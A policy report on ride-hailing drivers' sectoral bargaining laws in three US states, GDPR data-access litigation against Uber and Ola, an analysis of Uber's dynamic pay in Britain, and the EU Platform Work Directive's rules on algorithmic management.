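Illinois has also dealt with free riding. Dues are voluntary, but any contract will cover every driver. The law therefore charges the companies 4 cents a trip, rising to 20 cents once the state certifies a union, and sets aside 16 of those cents as a grant to the union for negotiating, enforcing the contract and teaching drivers their rights. The union would receive $160,000 for every million trips. The grant gives the union a steady income in a workforce with high turnover, but it also means the union could survive without persuading many drivers to join.

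### Where the software is off limits

California and Illinois both let each company keep "exclusive control" over its pricing, software and algorithm, among other things, and forbid any agreement that would take that control away. Yet drivers in both states may bargain over their earnings, which the algorithm largely determines.

These provisions can probably coexist, though they would limit what drivers can bargain for. Suppose a passenger pays $30 and the app offers the driver $14. A contract could presumably guarantee at least $18 for a trip of that length, because the company could still calculate its offers however it liked above the minimum. A clause requiring the app to offer every driver the same sum for the same trip would dictate how the algorithm works, and the company could argue that the law forbids it. A cap on the take rate, the share of the customer's payment that the platform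 keeps, is a less clear case. It would protect drivers' pay, but it would also tie that pay to the passenger's fare, which the company controls. No arbitrator has had to decide which clauses are allowed, because neither state has a contract yet.

The Massachusetts law has no such clause. It requires the companies to bargain over "wages, benefits, and terms and conditions of work", which could include how the app sets pay. The union can therefore ask for a pay formula, though it may never win one. Massachusetts is also the only one of the three states where voters passed the law by ballot. The other two laws came from legislatures, where companies have more chance to negotiate over the wording.

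Even where workers can't bargain over the software, a contract can make its results visible. In Illinois, an agreement must address earnings data unless both sides waive the subject. This data comes as an itemised receipt within 24 hours of each ride, showing what the passenger paid, what the driver received, the fees and the tip. In the example above, the receipt would show that the company kept a little over half of the $30, before any outside costs. If drivers pooled a few hundred receipts, they could see whether the take rate varies by time, place or person. In California, an arbitrator can impose terms on receipts and on the information in ride offers, but can't impose pay above the state's existing minimum.

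All three laws also make it an unfair practice for a company to refuse to give the union relevant information it needs for bargaining. The California and Illinois clauses give companies control of their algorithms but do not mention secrecy. A union could therefore ask how the software sets pay, although the companies would probably call the answer a trade secret.

The Massachusetts talks have come closest to bargaining over software on the issue of deactivation. Mike Vartabedian, the union's principal officer, told Solis that the app had shut out drivers who shared a name with someone else. Some drivers also reported failing the photo check because they had shaved or had taken the picture outside the car. An appeal would fix such a mistake only after the driver had lost days of work. The union and the companies disagree about what happens before the account closes. Lyft wants drivers to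 have "meaningful recourse" but also wants to act quickly on serious safety concerns. A contract could allow immediate suspension after a report of assault, for example, but require a person to look at a failed photo before suspending the driver.

### Is bargaining without employee status worth having?

The Rideshare Drivers Union, which was founded in Los Angeles in 2019 and claims more than 20,000 members, thinks the second route legitimises a business model with no real wage floor. The union estimates, according to Fong, that California drivers take home an average of about $6.20 an hour after expenses, counting time spent waiting. Its president, Nicole Moore, puts take-home pay at about a quarter of the gross. Gridwise, which makes an app for gig workers, has published a median of $21.92 per hour of driving, and a quarter of that is $5.48.

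The figures depend heavily on assumptions about waiting time and car costs. If a driver is on trips for 36 minutes of each hour online, $21.92 an hour falls to about $13.15. If the driver also covers 15 miles in that hour, subtracting the 57.5 cents a mile that #DeclineNow allowed for the car leaves $4.53, while subtracting 30 cents a mile, which is closer to the bare running costs, leaves $8.65. The union's estimate falls within that range, all of which is far below the $15 minimum wage in Illinois.

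The critics are right that the second route sets a weak pay floor, but so does the first in British Columbia. California already guarantees drivers 120% of the minimum wage, plus a mileage allowance, under Proposition 22, the 2020 ballot measure that classes them as contractors. The wage guarantee counts only the time between accepting a trip and finishing it, so a driver who is busy for 36 minutes of an hour is guaranteed 72% of the minimum wage for that hour. British Columbia treats the same kind of worker as an employee, but its floor is also 120% of the minimum wage and excludes waiting time. In Massachusetts, a 2024 settlement between the companies and the state's attorney general guarantees at least $32.50 an hour, again only for time on trips. Just Eat's couriers in Spain, by contrast, have a contract that pays them for waiting time.

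The critics' case is strongest in Illinois. If a company complies in good faith with the state's bargaining law, the law treats it as having satisfied many other state laws, including those on minimum wage, paid leave, workers' compensation and unemployment insurance. This applies even before there is a contract, but lapses after five years if the state has not approved one. Once the state approves a contract, cities such as Chicago can no longer set their own rules on drivers' pay. Few drivers were receiving the state protections anyway, since the companies treat them as contractors, but drivers lose the chance to win those protections in court by proving that they are employees. In return, an arbitrator may set pay that "may substantially exceed any statutory minimum wage" and must consider whether drivers would still need public benefits.

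Fong draws a warning from California's fast-food industry, where a union campaign tried to make chains jointly liable for labour violations by their franchisees. The chains agreed to a $20 minimum wage and a council of workers and managers in exchange for dropping the liability clause. The governor then delayed appointing a chair, and the council has not met for over a year. Drivers could similarly give up their claim to be employees for a bargaining body that becomes inactive. But the fast-food workers did get the $20 minimum wage, which the drivers have not.

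Supporters point to the number of people covered. *Fast Facts About Massachusetts Rideshare Sectoral Bargaining*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes the Massachusetts unit as the largest new one in the American private sector in 85 years. The think tank also regards mediation and arbitration as protection against companies that stall. Its *New Illinois Law Continues Momentum for Rideshare Sectoral Bargaining* describes Illinois as the third state in less than two years to adopt rideshare sectoral bargaining. Together, the three campaigns claim 970,000 drivers, nearly a thousand times as many as the Victoria contract covers.

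So far, those drivers have a right to bargain but no contract. It is too early to call that a failure, since the Victoria drivers took nine months to get from certification to ratification with one company in one city, and the Massachusetts union had been certified for only six months when its drivers rallied. The supporters' point about arbitration is also sound. Federal law requires employers to bargain with their employees' union, but nobody can impose a first contract. Amazon contested the Staten Island warehouse vote and refused to negotiate, even though nobody disputes that those workers are employees. In California, however, arbitration gives drivers incomplete protection, because the companies can reject an arbitrator's recommendations on pay and keep the rest.

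The companies' main argument is flexibility. Uber promised in a statement to Fortune (2026) that driver flexibility would "remain the foundation" as it worked with the Massachusetts union, and Lyft wants any deal to keep rides affordable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, is more hostile. Its director of employment policy research, Billet (2026), called the Illinois proposal a sweeping, state-run bargaining system for a single industry.

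The argument that contractors would lose flexibility by bargaining is weak. California forbids any agreement that restricts drivers' freedom to choose their work, and Massachusetts drivers can join the union and still work for several apps. According to the law firm Proskauer, Uber and Lyft backed California's bargaining bill, along with another that cut the insurance they must carry. The bargaining bill also left them in charge of their algorithms, which suits companies that mostly want to avoid becoming employers.

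The argument is stronger against employee status. Foodora left Canada in 2020, a few months after Ontario's labour board ruled that its couriers could unionise, and Deliveroo left Spain in 2021 as the government was making platforms hire their riders. Both companies gave commercial reasons for leaving and faced bigger rivals, so the rules may only have hastened their exit. Uber has stayed in Victoria and Just Eat in Spain.

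The objection is strongest against paying drivers for the time they wait. When New York City introduced a minimum pay formula in 2019 that took waiting time into account, Uber and Lyft began to limit how many drivers could be logged on at once. Drivers who could log on earned more per hour, but others were locked out. Just Eat's Spanish couriers work scheduled shifts for much the same reason, since a company that pays for waiting time will limit how many people can wait. A union that wins minimum pay for every hour, including waiting time, will then have to bargain over who gets the hours.

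## What have data access rights revealed and won?

The union for Massachusetts drivers can now ask Uber and Lyft for the information it needs in contract talks. Drivers in Britain and the European Union can demand information without a union. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has let people make a data access request, which asks an organisation for the data it holds on them. In some cases the organisation must also explain its automated decisions. Britain kept the law when it left the EU.

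### The rights workers have used

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. If software alone makes decisions about them that have legal or similarly serious effects, the organisation must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation has a month to answer any request, plus two more if the request is complex, and it usually can't charge.

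Article 20 lets people take certain data away in a format that other software can read, so a courier could pass a location history to a union. Regulators interpret the article as covering data the courier entered and data the app recorded, but not scores the company calculated from that data. A courier who wants to see a fraud score has to rely on Article 15.

Article 22 lets an organisation leave a serious decision entirely to software only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Britain has since loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make most such decisions without meeting those conditions, as long as they tell people and offer a human review.

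A driver's rights therefore depend heavily on whether a human took part in the decision. A driver whose account is closed automatically can demand an explanation and a review. If an employee considered the case properly, the driver can still get the data but has a weaker claim to the reasoning. Companies that want to avoid explaining a decision have an incentive to argue that an employee reviewed it.

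These rights should also cover the baristas who work for Mona, the AI agent in Stockholm, though all the workplace rulings so far concern platforms.

### Uber and Ola in court

Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company then operating in Britain, ran their European business through Dutch companies, so British drivers sued them in Amsterdam. The drivers belonged to the App Drivers and Couriers Union and had help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit founded by the campaigner James Farrar.

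Three cases reached the appeal court, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In one, six British drivers wanted data from Uber, and in another, three drivers wanted data from Ola. In the third, four drivers, one of them based in Portugal, challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts over alleged fraud.

In their data requests, Uber's drivers asked how the company matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated their average ratings. Ola's drivers wanted to see their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", and to learn how the company allocated trips, according to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the Ola judgment.

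Uber argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they wanted the data for purposes other than protecting their privacy. The Amsterdam District Court rejected this argument in March 2021. People do not have to give a reason for a request, and the court saw no abuse in wanting evidence for a dispute with the company.

The drivers did less well on automated decisions. The District Court accepted Uber's account that its employees had reviewed the fraud cases, so the four drivers lost. But it found that Ola had deducted money from drivers' earnings without human involvement. Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, told Pitane Blue that, as far as he knew, no court had previously found that drivers were subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

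Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* describes two of the drivers' objections to the 2021 rulings. The first was that drivers had to show that a decision was automated before they could demand an explanation, although the company held the evidence. The second was that the court let Uber blur the start and end points of trips to protect passengers. Worker Info Exchange feared that this blurring would make it harder to claim employment rights, and exact locations would certainly help drivers prove their mileage or unpaid working time.

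The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely ruled in their favour. It found that allocating rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for fraud all counted as automated decisions. These decisions affected drivers seriously enough for the law to apply, because they determine who works and for how much. The court ordered Uber and Ola to provide specified personal data and explain the logic of some of the systems.

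The companies had argued that explanations would undermine their security and expose trade secrets. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court did not accept that they could withhold what drivers needed to understand a decision. In three of the four cases where drivers' accounts had been closed, the court also rejected Uber's claim that humans had made the decisions. Uber had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software, according to Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026).

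To satisfy this test, the reviewer has to be able to disagree with the software's result, which requires knowing what the result was based on. An employer can't satisfy it just by having an employee click "approve".

In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber still had not complied with the order to explain its decisions to two of the drivers. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, equal to 146 days of non-compliance at €4,000 a day, and another €4,000 for each further day. More than three years after the first case began in July 2020, the two drivers did not have a full explanation. The penalty is the largest sum that any of these drivers won, and Uber owed it only because it had not complied with the court's order.

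### Later rulings and fines

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, clarified the right to an explanation in February 2025. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a phone contract after an automated credit check. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had run the check, how it had reached its result.

In case C-203/22, the court ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a vague description would be enough. The court suggested that a company could tell the person how different data would have changed the result. For example, a driver flagged for fraud might learn that the software counted 12 trips with unusual routes and would not have flagged the account for eight.

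Under the judgment, a company can also no longer refuse disclosure just by claiming trade secrecy. It must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's. This is more cautious than the Amsterdam judges' answer, because the company can still win.

An earlier Court of Justice ruling limits how far a company can use human involvement as a defence. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court found that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever uses the score relies on it heavily. A platform that closes accounts after a brief look at a fraud score could face the same argument.

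Regulators can act without waiting for a driver to sue. In January 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million for making it too hard for drivers to exercise their rights, after complaints from more than 170 French drivers. The fine was about 0.03% of Uber's 2023 revenue of about $37 billion. Later that year the authority fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection. Italy's regulator fined Deliveroo €2.5 million in 2021 over how it processed riders' data.

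Fines like these go to the state, so the drivers who complained do not receive a share. They may still benefit if the company simplifies its forms or answers faster.

### What 258 drivers learned about Uber's pay

The most detailed evidence from access requests concerns dynamic pay. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange for two years to analyse the records of 258 British Uber drivers. The drivers authorised the organisation to request their data from Uber, which supplied records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

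Uber used to calculate British fares from distance and time, and kept a fixed commission of 20%, later 25%. In early 2023 it began to set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid, and barred them from asking. One driver told the researchers that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32.

Uber's replies still contained the fares. A typical reply held 40 to 45 files, most of them tables from different parts of Uber's systems. No number linked a trip to its payment, so the researchers matched trips to payments by time.

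Suppose one file records a fare of £20 for a trip that ended at 18:42, and another records a payment of £13 to the driver at the same moment. Uber's take rate on the trip was:

$$\frac{20 - 13}{20} = 35\%$$

Uber's share depends on what counts as the fare. With a £2 discount, the passenger would have paid £18, but Binns and colleagues would still use £20 because they regard the full price as Uber's real valuation of the trip. Uber deducts discounts in the weekly averages it now shows drivers, so it would count £5 as its share, or 28% of what the passenger paid. Uber's method seems fairer here, since Uber never received the £2, but discounts on a few such trips do not explain a 50% cut.

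The researchers also had to choose how to measure hours. Uber counts working time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a wider definition that includes time spent logged in and ready to work. Participants at a workshop with 15 drivers called the graph based on the wider definition "the real line".

| | Before dynamic pay | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting all time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 |
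| Hourly pay, by Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Hourly pay of the 114 drivers with records for both years, all time available | £18.52 | £17.07 |
| Uber's mean take rate | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median take rate | 25% | 29% |

The hourly figures compare the year before the change with the year after it, before fuel, insurance and repair costs. The first two rows, which are adjusted for inflation, show a fall of 14% by the wider definition but only 3% by Uber's. Much of the difference comes from unpaid waiting. In most months after the start of 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers. Uber could increase that waiting without paying for it by recruiting more drivers, and the workshop participants believed it had done so.

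The 114 drivers are the better comparison, because the overall average also includes people who joined later. Of these, 93 (about four in five) earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues describe these drivers' drop in hourly earnings as larger than the overall drop, but the figures in the table show a smaller one, perhaps because only some of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

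Uber's mean and median take rates can differ and both be accurate. If Uber kept 5%, 26%, 29%, 30% and 35% of the fares on five trips, its mean take rate would be 25%, pulled down by the first trip, and its median would be 29%. If those fares were £8, £12, £15, £20 and £40, Uber would keep £27.87 of the £95, or 29%. That is more than the mean because Uber takes a bigger share of the expensive trips, as Binns and colleagues found in the real data. So Uber could truthfully tell drivers that its average cut was stable while keeping more of the money overall. The University of Oxford (2025) announced the results as a rise in commission from around 25% to 29%, without specifying that this was the median.

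### How far to trust the results

The paper estimates that Uber's surplus per hour of driving, the money left after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. It mentions adjusting hourly pay for inflation, but doesn't mention adjusting the surplus. Retail prices in Britain rose by more than a quarter between the two periods, so if the surplus figures weren't adjusted, the real increase would be closer to 8%.

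The paper also concludes that dynamic pay made earnings harder to predict. The researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested how well they predicted pay in another. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative score is worse. Models trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but models trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023.

Drivers' older knowledge evidently still had value despite the large break, because models trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 for 2024, and those trained on 2017 data did equally well. The break may be due to a problem with the 2022 records. Uber changed its systems in February that year, and from then until dynamic pay began, a field that had held the passenger's fare no longer did. Models trained on 2023 data also predicted 2024 well, so drivers could probably learn the new pattern in time.

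The sample is small compared with Britain's 100,000 Uber drivers, and people who sign up with a campaigning organisation may have had more trouble with Uber than most. Traffic, demand and the number of drivers also changed over the same period, so the study can't establish that dynamic pay caused the fall in hourly earnings. The evidence for the change in take rates is stronger, because a fixed commission could not have made Uber's share of fares vary so much.

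Drivers who maintained their hourly pay tended to accept slightly more of the trips Uber offered. This fits the workshop drivers' suspicion that Uber favours people who rarely refuse trips. But the difference was small, and drivers may simply accept more trips when they get better offers.

An Uber spokesperson told TaxiPoint, "We do not recognise the figures in this report," and said the company's British drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025. Shared among 100,000 drivers, that is about £770 a week each. These figures do not show whether hourly pay fell, because the statement doesn't give the hours worked and total earnings rise when more people drive.

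Worker Info Exchange's own estimate is also weak. It calculated that British drivers had lost $1.6 billion in a year, but it based this on a rise in Uber's worldwide commission from 20% to 30%. The study it had just helped to produce found that the mean commission in Britain was 25% both before and after the change.

Unions quickly put the study to use. TaxiPoint's *GMB Union backs call for action on Uber's dynamic pricing model* reports that the GMB, which represents some Uber drivers, welcomed it as support for what members had reported. The TUC, the federation of British unions, calls it the most comprehensive evidence on dynamic pay in the country. Campaigners can now cite Uber's own records, but the study has not yet led to a pay rise for drivers.

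### Tools for pooling data

A single driver's records can reveal a 35% cut on one trip, but drivers have to pool their records to find out that four in five of them are worse off. Researchers and worker groups have built several tools for pooling records, and most do not depend on the GDPR.

Shipt Calculator began with workers for Shipt, an American grocery-delivery app that had replaced a simple pay formula with a secret one. The tool combined screenshots of pay that workers sent in, and showed that the new formula affected them unevenly, much as dynamic pay did at Uber. An average would have hidden this, and so would a chat group where those who had gained and those who had lost argued over whose experience was typical.

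FairFare, another American project, collects drivers' trip data to estimate Uber's and Lyft's take rates. It had more effect on the law. Binns and colleagues write that it influenced a Colorado act requiring the companies to give drivers information about a ride's fare, distance and direction before they accept it. Colorado drivers now receive some of the information that British drivers have to extract from 40 files.

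*Gig2Gether* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool meant to bring together people who do different kinds of gig work. Workers could use it to record income and expenses, plan their work, see combined statistics and post stories about their jobs. Sixteen workers from three platforms tried it for seven days. They exchanged advice across platforms and used the records to reflect on their finances. They also thought such a tool could help them work out how algorithms behave, or persuade lawmakers to act on safety and pay.

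Those larger uses remained ideas, as one would expect from a one-week trial with 16 people. The trial is useful mainly for showing why someone might upload data. Pooling data has its own free-riding problem, because everyone can read the published results whether or not they contributed. Help with taxes or planning gives each user a private reason to keep uploading, like the member-only benefits Olson described.

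Pooled records would also help chat groups. Hsieh and colleagues note that online forums help workers with immediate problems but are poorly suited to tracking grievances over time. Workers in a WhatsApp group can quickly establish that a bonus has changed, but a union negotiating months later needs to know how often it changed and who lost money.

The data with the clearest effect on pay came from companies that a public authority ordered to share it. New York City required Uber and Lyft to submit trip records, and the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich used them to design the city's 2019 minimum pay formula. The records covered the whole industry, so nobody could dismiss them as the experience of a few hundred volunteers, and the city had the power to turn the results into a rule. Researchers have since done similar analyses for Seattle and Massachusetts.

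### What a data request cannot do

The GDPR gives rights to individuals, so a union can't ask Uber for all its members' records at once. It has to get each person's permission, make the requests and combine the answers. Binns and colleagues say their study would have been impossible without Worker Info Exchange's sustained effort, which included complaints to regulators and legal help when platforms resisted.

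Companies also decide what to record and how. When Uber changed the fare field in 2022, it left a one-year gap in the take-rate data that no driver could fill. Privacy law sometimes limits what companies can disclose, because a driver's trip records also show where passengers went.

Challenging a refused or incomplete response to a data request takes months or years. A campaign studying an algorithm may be able to wait that long, but a driver who has just lost an account needs an answer before the rent is due. By the time an answer arrives, the company may have replaced the system it describes.

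A data access request does not oblige a company to change anything, even if the company replies promptly and in full. A driver who learns that Uber kept 35% of a fare has no right under the GDPR to a smaller cut. Drivers can use the information only if it shows that Uber is breaking a law, if they have a union contract to negotiate, or if enough colleagues are willing to log off. In Britain, the hours in the records could support claims for the minimum wage, because the Supreme Court counts waiting time as work. Better records of the share of fares Uber keeps would mostly help a union negotiate.

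Privacy International, a British campaign group, made a similar point in *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026). It considers transparency necessary but not sufficient, and sees collective bargaining as an important way to obtain it. If a company objects that the information is secret, representatives could receive it in confidence.

One proposal is for companies to keep a public register of the algorithms that manage workers, which would reduce the need for individual data requests. The register would list each algorithm's purpose, the data it uses, how much each factor matters and what human reviewers can overrule. In *Time to deliver answers* (2025), Privacy International and 11 other organisations asked Just Eat, Deliveroo and Uber to create such registers and let workers' representatives test the algorithms. The EU's Platform Work Directive will also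 impose some disclosure duties.

### The fight over narrowing the right

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. One change would make it easier for organisations to refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber lost a similar argument in 2021. The change would also narrow a 2023 Court of Justice ruling that a patient could obtain medical records without giving a reason, even if the patient wanted them in order to sue a dentist.

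The European Trade Union Institute, a research body linked to Europe's unions, applied the Commission's changes to four past cases, including those against Uber and Ola. According to Turki, it concluded that the drivers would have found it harder to win. Platforms could claim that a request was about an employment dispute, and workers might need more precise requests or a lawyer to obtain data that their employer already had. The institute's Aida Ponce Del Castillo warned that workers could correctly suspect their employer of illegal surveillance but have no way to prove it.

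The proposal would also change Article 22. At present, a company may have trouble claiming that it needed to automate a decision if a human could have made it just as effectively. After the change, that would no longer be enough to defeat the claim. Uber could then argue that its contracts with drivers made automated fraud detection necessary. Drivers could presumably still ask for a human review, but they would find it harder to argue that software should not have decided in the first place.

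The Commission presents the package as simplification and expects it to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers every law in the package, so it is a poor guide to what employers would save on access requests. There is still a reasonable case for some limit on the right, because answering a request can mean searching years of emails, and some people make requests to extract a settlement. The Commission's examples of abuse include offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, and provoking a refusal to claim compensation.

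The drivers in Amsterdam did neither, but the phrase "purposes other than the protection of their data" could cover much more than the Commission's examples. A driver accused of fraud who asks which trips caused the flag is both checking whether Uber's data are accurate and gathering evidence against Uber. If a company can refuse a request because of the second purpose, the right will be weakest for workers in a dispute, when they need it most. A rule limited to those examples would deal with the abuse while harming workers much less.

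Member states' governments have already resisted parts of the proposal in the Council of the EU. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes another draft, which made clear that employers could not use a proposed exemption from the duty to tell people how an organisation uses their data.

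These revisions disappointed supporters of reform. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council was leaving more to the same regulators whose strict interpretations had made reform necessary. By July, industry was calling the wider deregulation drive too slow and digital rights groups were saying it went too far, according to Stan's *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026). The European Trade Union Confederation's *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley* rejects the premise that weaker safeguards would make Europe more competitive.

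The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. Under a narrower definition, a company might have argued that some records it held on workers under a code number were no longer personal data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes beforehand.

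The European Parliament still has to agree its own position before the two sides can negotiate a final text. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl expected a position in February 2027, but on 7 December the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of disagreements within the largest group, the centre-right EPP. Nordic business groups used the pause to propose seven amendments of their own. Until the two institutions agree, the rules the Amsterdam drivers relied on remain in force in the EU.

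## What say do the new laws give worker representatives?

Under the GDPR, drivers must request data themselves, and a union can only collect the answers. Newer laws give some rights directly to worker representatives, such as unions and elected delegates. The value of these rights depends on what a company must do before it changes its software.

Suppose a delivery company plans to replace a flat fee with dynamic pay. If the law only requires it to inform worker representatives, it can send them a description of the new system and then switch the system on. If it has to consult them, it must also discuss their objections before it decides, but it can still go ahead without their agreement. If it needs their agreement, it has to wait until they consent or a neutral body settles the dispute. Lawyers call the two weaker duties together information and consultation rights.

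### What platforms must disclose

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, applies to companies that organise paid work online or through an app and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The directive binds governments, which must pass national laws to carry it out.

Platforms must tell workers which data their monitoring systems collect, why, and who receives it. They must also disclose the main parameters of systems that make or support decisions, and the relative importance of each parameter. If refusing an order lowers a courier's chance of getting the next one, the platform should tell the courier so, and whether refusals count for more than distance from the restaurant. The platform does not have to publish its formula. It must also give its grounds for closing accounts or refusing payment.

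Each worker gets a short version of this information by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and on request. Representatives get the detailed version before the platform starts using a system, before such changes, and on request. Drivers had to sue Uber in Amsterdam for explanations that platforms would now have to provide from the start.

Representatives can also ask for the number of people working through the platform, their average weekly hours and their average income. A union could use these figures to check whether a platform is recruiting more people while hours and income fall, which would suggest a growing oversupply of labour. But the directive does not define "hours worked", so the dispute with Uber over waiting time could recur. Averages would also hide differences between workers, as they did in the British records.

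To learn about those differences, workers would still need to pool their own data. The directive makes this easier by letting them take their ratings and reviews with them. If a worker asks, the platform must also send the data directly to a third party, such as a union.

### Forbidden data and human decisions

Platforms may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or their private conversations, including conversations with colleagues and representatives. They may not collect data on people who are neither working nor offering to work. They may not infer a worker's union membership, health, ethnic origin, migration status or political opinions, or use data to predict whether someone will organise, bargain or strike.

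These bans would stop a platform from scoring couriers by their likelihood of joining a log-off, but they might not have prevented what happened at Deliveroo in Italy. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna, which found that the company's system had unlawfully penalised riders who missed work by cutting their access to shifts, even when they were sick or on strike. The system treated every absence alike, so it penalised strikers without having to predict strikes. The directive protects better against this by requiring platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with representatives involved. If the evaluation finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent further infringements, which could include changing or abandoning the system.

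Another ban covers biometric identification, in which software compares a person's face with a database of many people's faces. It appears to allow checking a selfie against the account holder's own photo, so European drivers could still lose work if the software fails to recognize them after they shave.

Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and provide a contact person to discuss it with. The worker can also request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

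Staff who oversee automated decisions must have the training and authority to overrule the software, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. The rule on closing accounts requires only that a human make the decision, but national courts would probably follow the Amsterdam appeal court and expect that person to be able to disagree with the software.

Data protection authorities will enforce most of these rules and can fine platforms up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, as they can under the GDPR. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, more than 80 times the fine it received in January 2024 over access to data.

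### Consultation for employees only

Platforms must consult employees' representatives on decisions likely to lead to new automated systems or to "substantial changes" in how they use existing ones. Courts will have to settle what counts as substantial. Switching from a flat fee to dynamic pay surely does, but cutting the lowest offer by a euro may not, even though it would affect couriers immediately.

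The representatives can choose an expert to help them examine the plan, so that a delegate who delivers food for a living doesn't have to judge a pricing model alone. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's costs, provided they are proportionate.

Few of these rights extend to self-employed workers, except those that concern personal data.

| Right under the directive | Employees | Self-employed |
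|---|---|---|
| Information on how automated systems work | Yes | Yes |
| Bans on processing certain data | Yes | Yes |
| Human decision on suspending or closing an account | Yes | Yes |
| Written reasons and review of decisions | Yes | Yes, with an exception for some traders |
| Private channel to contact colleagues and representatives | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed information for representatives | Yes | Only to protect personal data |
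| Assessment of the software's risks to health and safety | Yes | No |
| Consultation on new systems | Yes | No |
| Expert paid by the platform | Above 250 workers | No |

The exception covers people who count as "business users" of an online marketplace under an earlier EU law, which has its own complaints procedure.

A platform can avoid consulting its couriers about its software by classing them as self-employed, and the presumption of employment is meant to prevent this. If the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the couriers are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. But the presumption applies in legal proceedings, so a worker, a representative or an authority has to start a case. Couriers who win can be consulted, but those at a similar platform may have to start their own case.

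Employees without representatives get only written notice of a new system. Few platform workers belong to unions, so many of those who gain employee status will at first get only this notice. Consultation with representatives must also follow the rules in an older EU law, which lets countries exempt businesses with fewer than 50 employees.

A platform must give workers a secure way to contact one another and their representatives, through its app or by similar means, and may not monitor the messages. This private channel could help workers form an organisation. Couriers in a busy city already have WhatsApp groups, but a newcomer has to know somebody to join one. A channel in the app could reach newcomers on their first day, as well as online workers who never meet. It will work only if workers trust the platform not to read their messages.

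### After the deadline

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to Haász (2026), writing for the Hungarian news site 444. About ten other countries had finished consulting unions and employers or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

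The delays have several causes, one of which is that some governments never wanted the law. Eunews (2024) reported that France voted against a weakened compromise in early 2024 and that Germany, Greece and Estonia abstained, which blocked it. Greece and Estonia changed their positions that March, and the compromise passed. France's labour minister later said that the country would miss the deadline. But political reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because Estonia was one of the four countries that finished on time.

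The compromise also left the hardest question, which facts show direction and control, to national law. Governments will face complaints from platforms if the test is strict and from unions if it is loose. Parekh and Bell, lawyers at the firm Littler, expected in *EU Platform Work Directive* that some countries would find the presumption and the rules on automated systems difficult. The Commission had helped governments with these questions for two years through an expert group and workshops, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

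*Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, asked the government for a draft law and suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher support a ban on subcontracted labour in this sector. Subcontracted couriers may have an employer with no control over the app, so consulting that employer about the software would achieve little. The directive requires equal protection for people who work through intermediaries but does not forbid their use.

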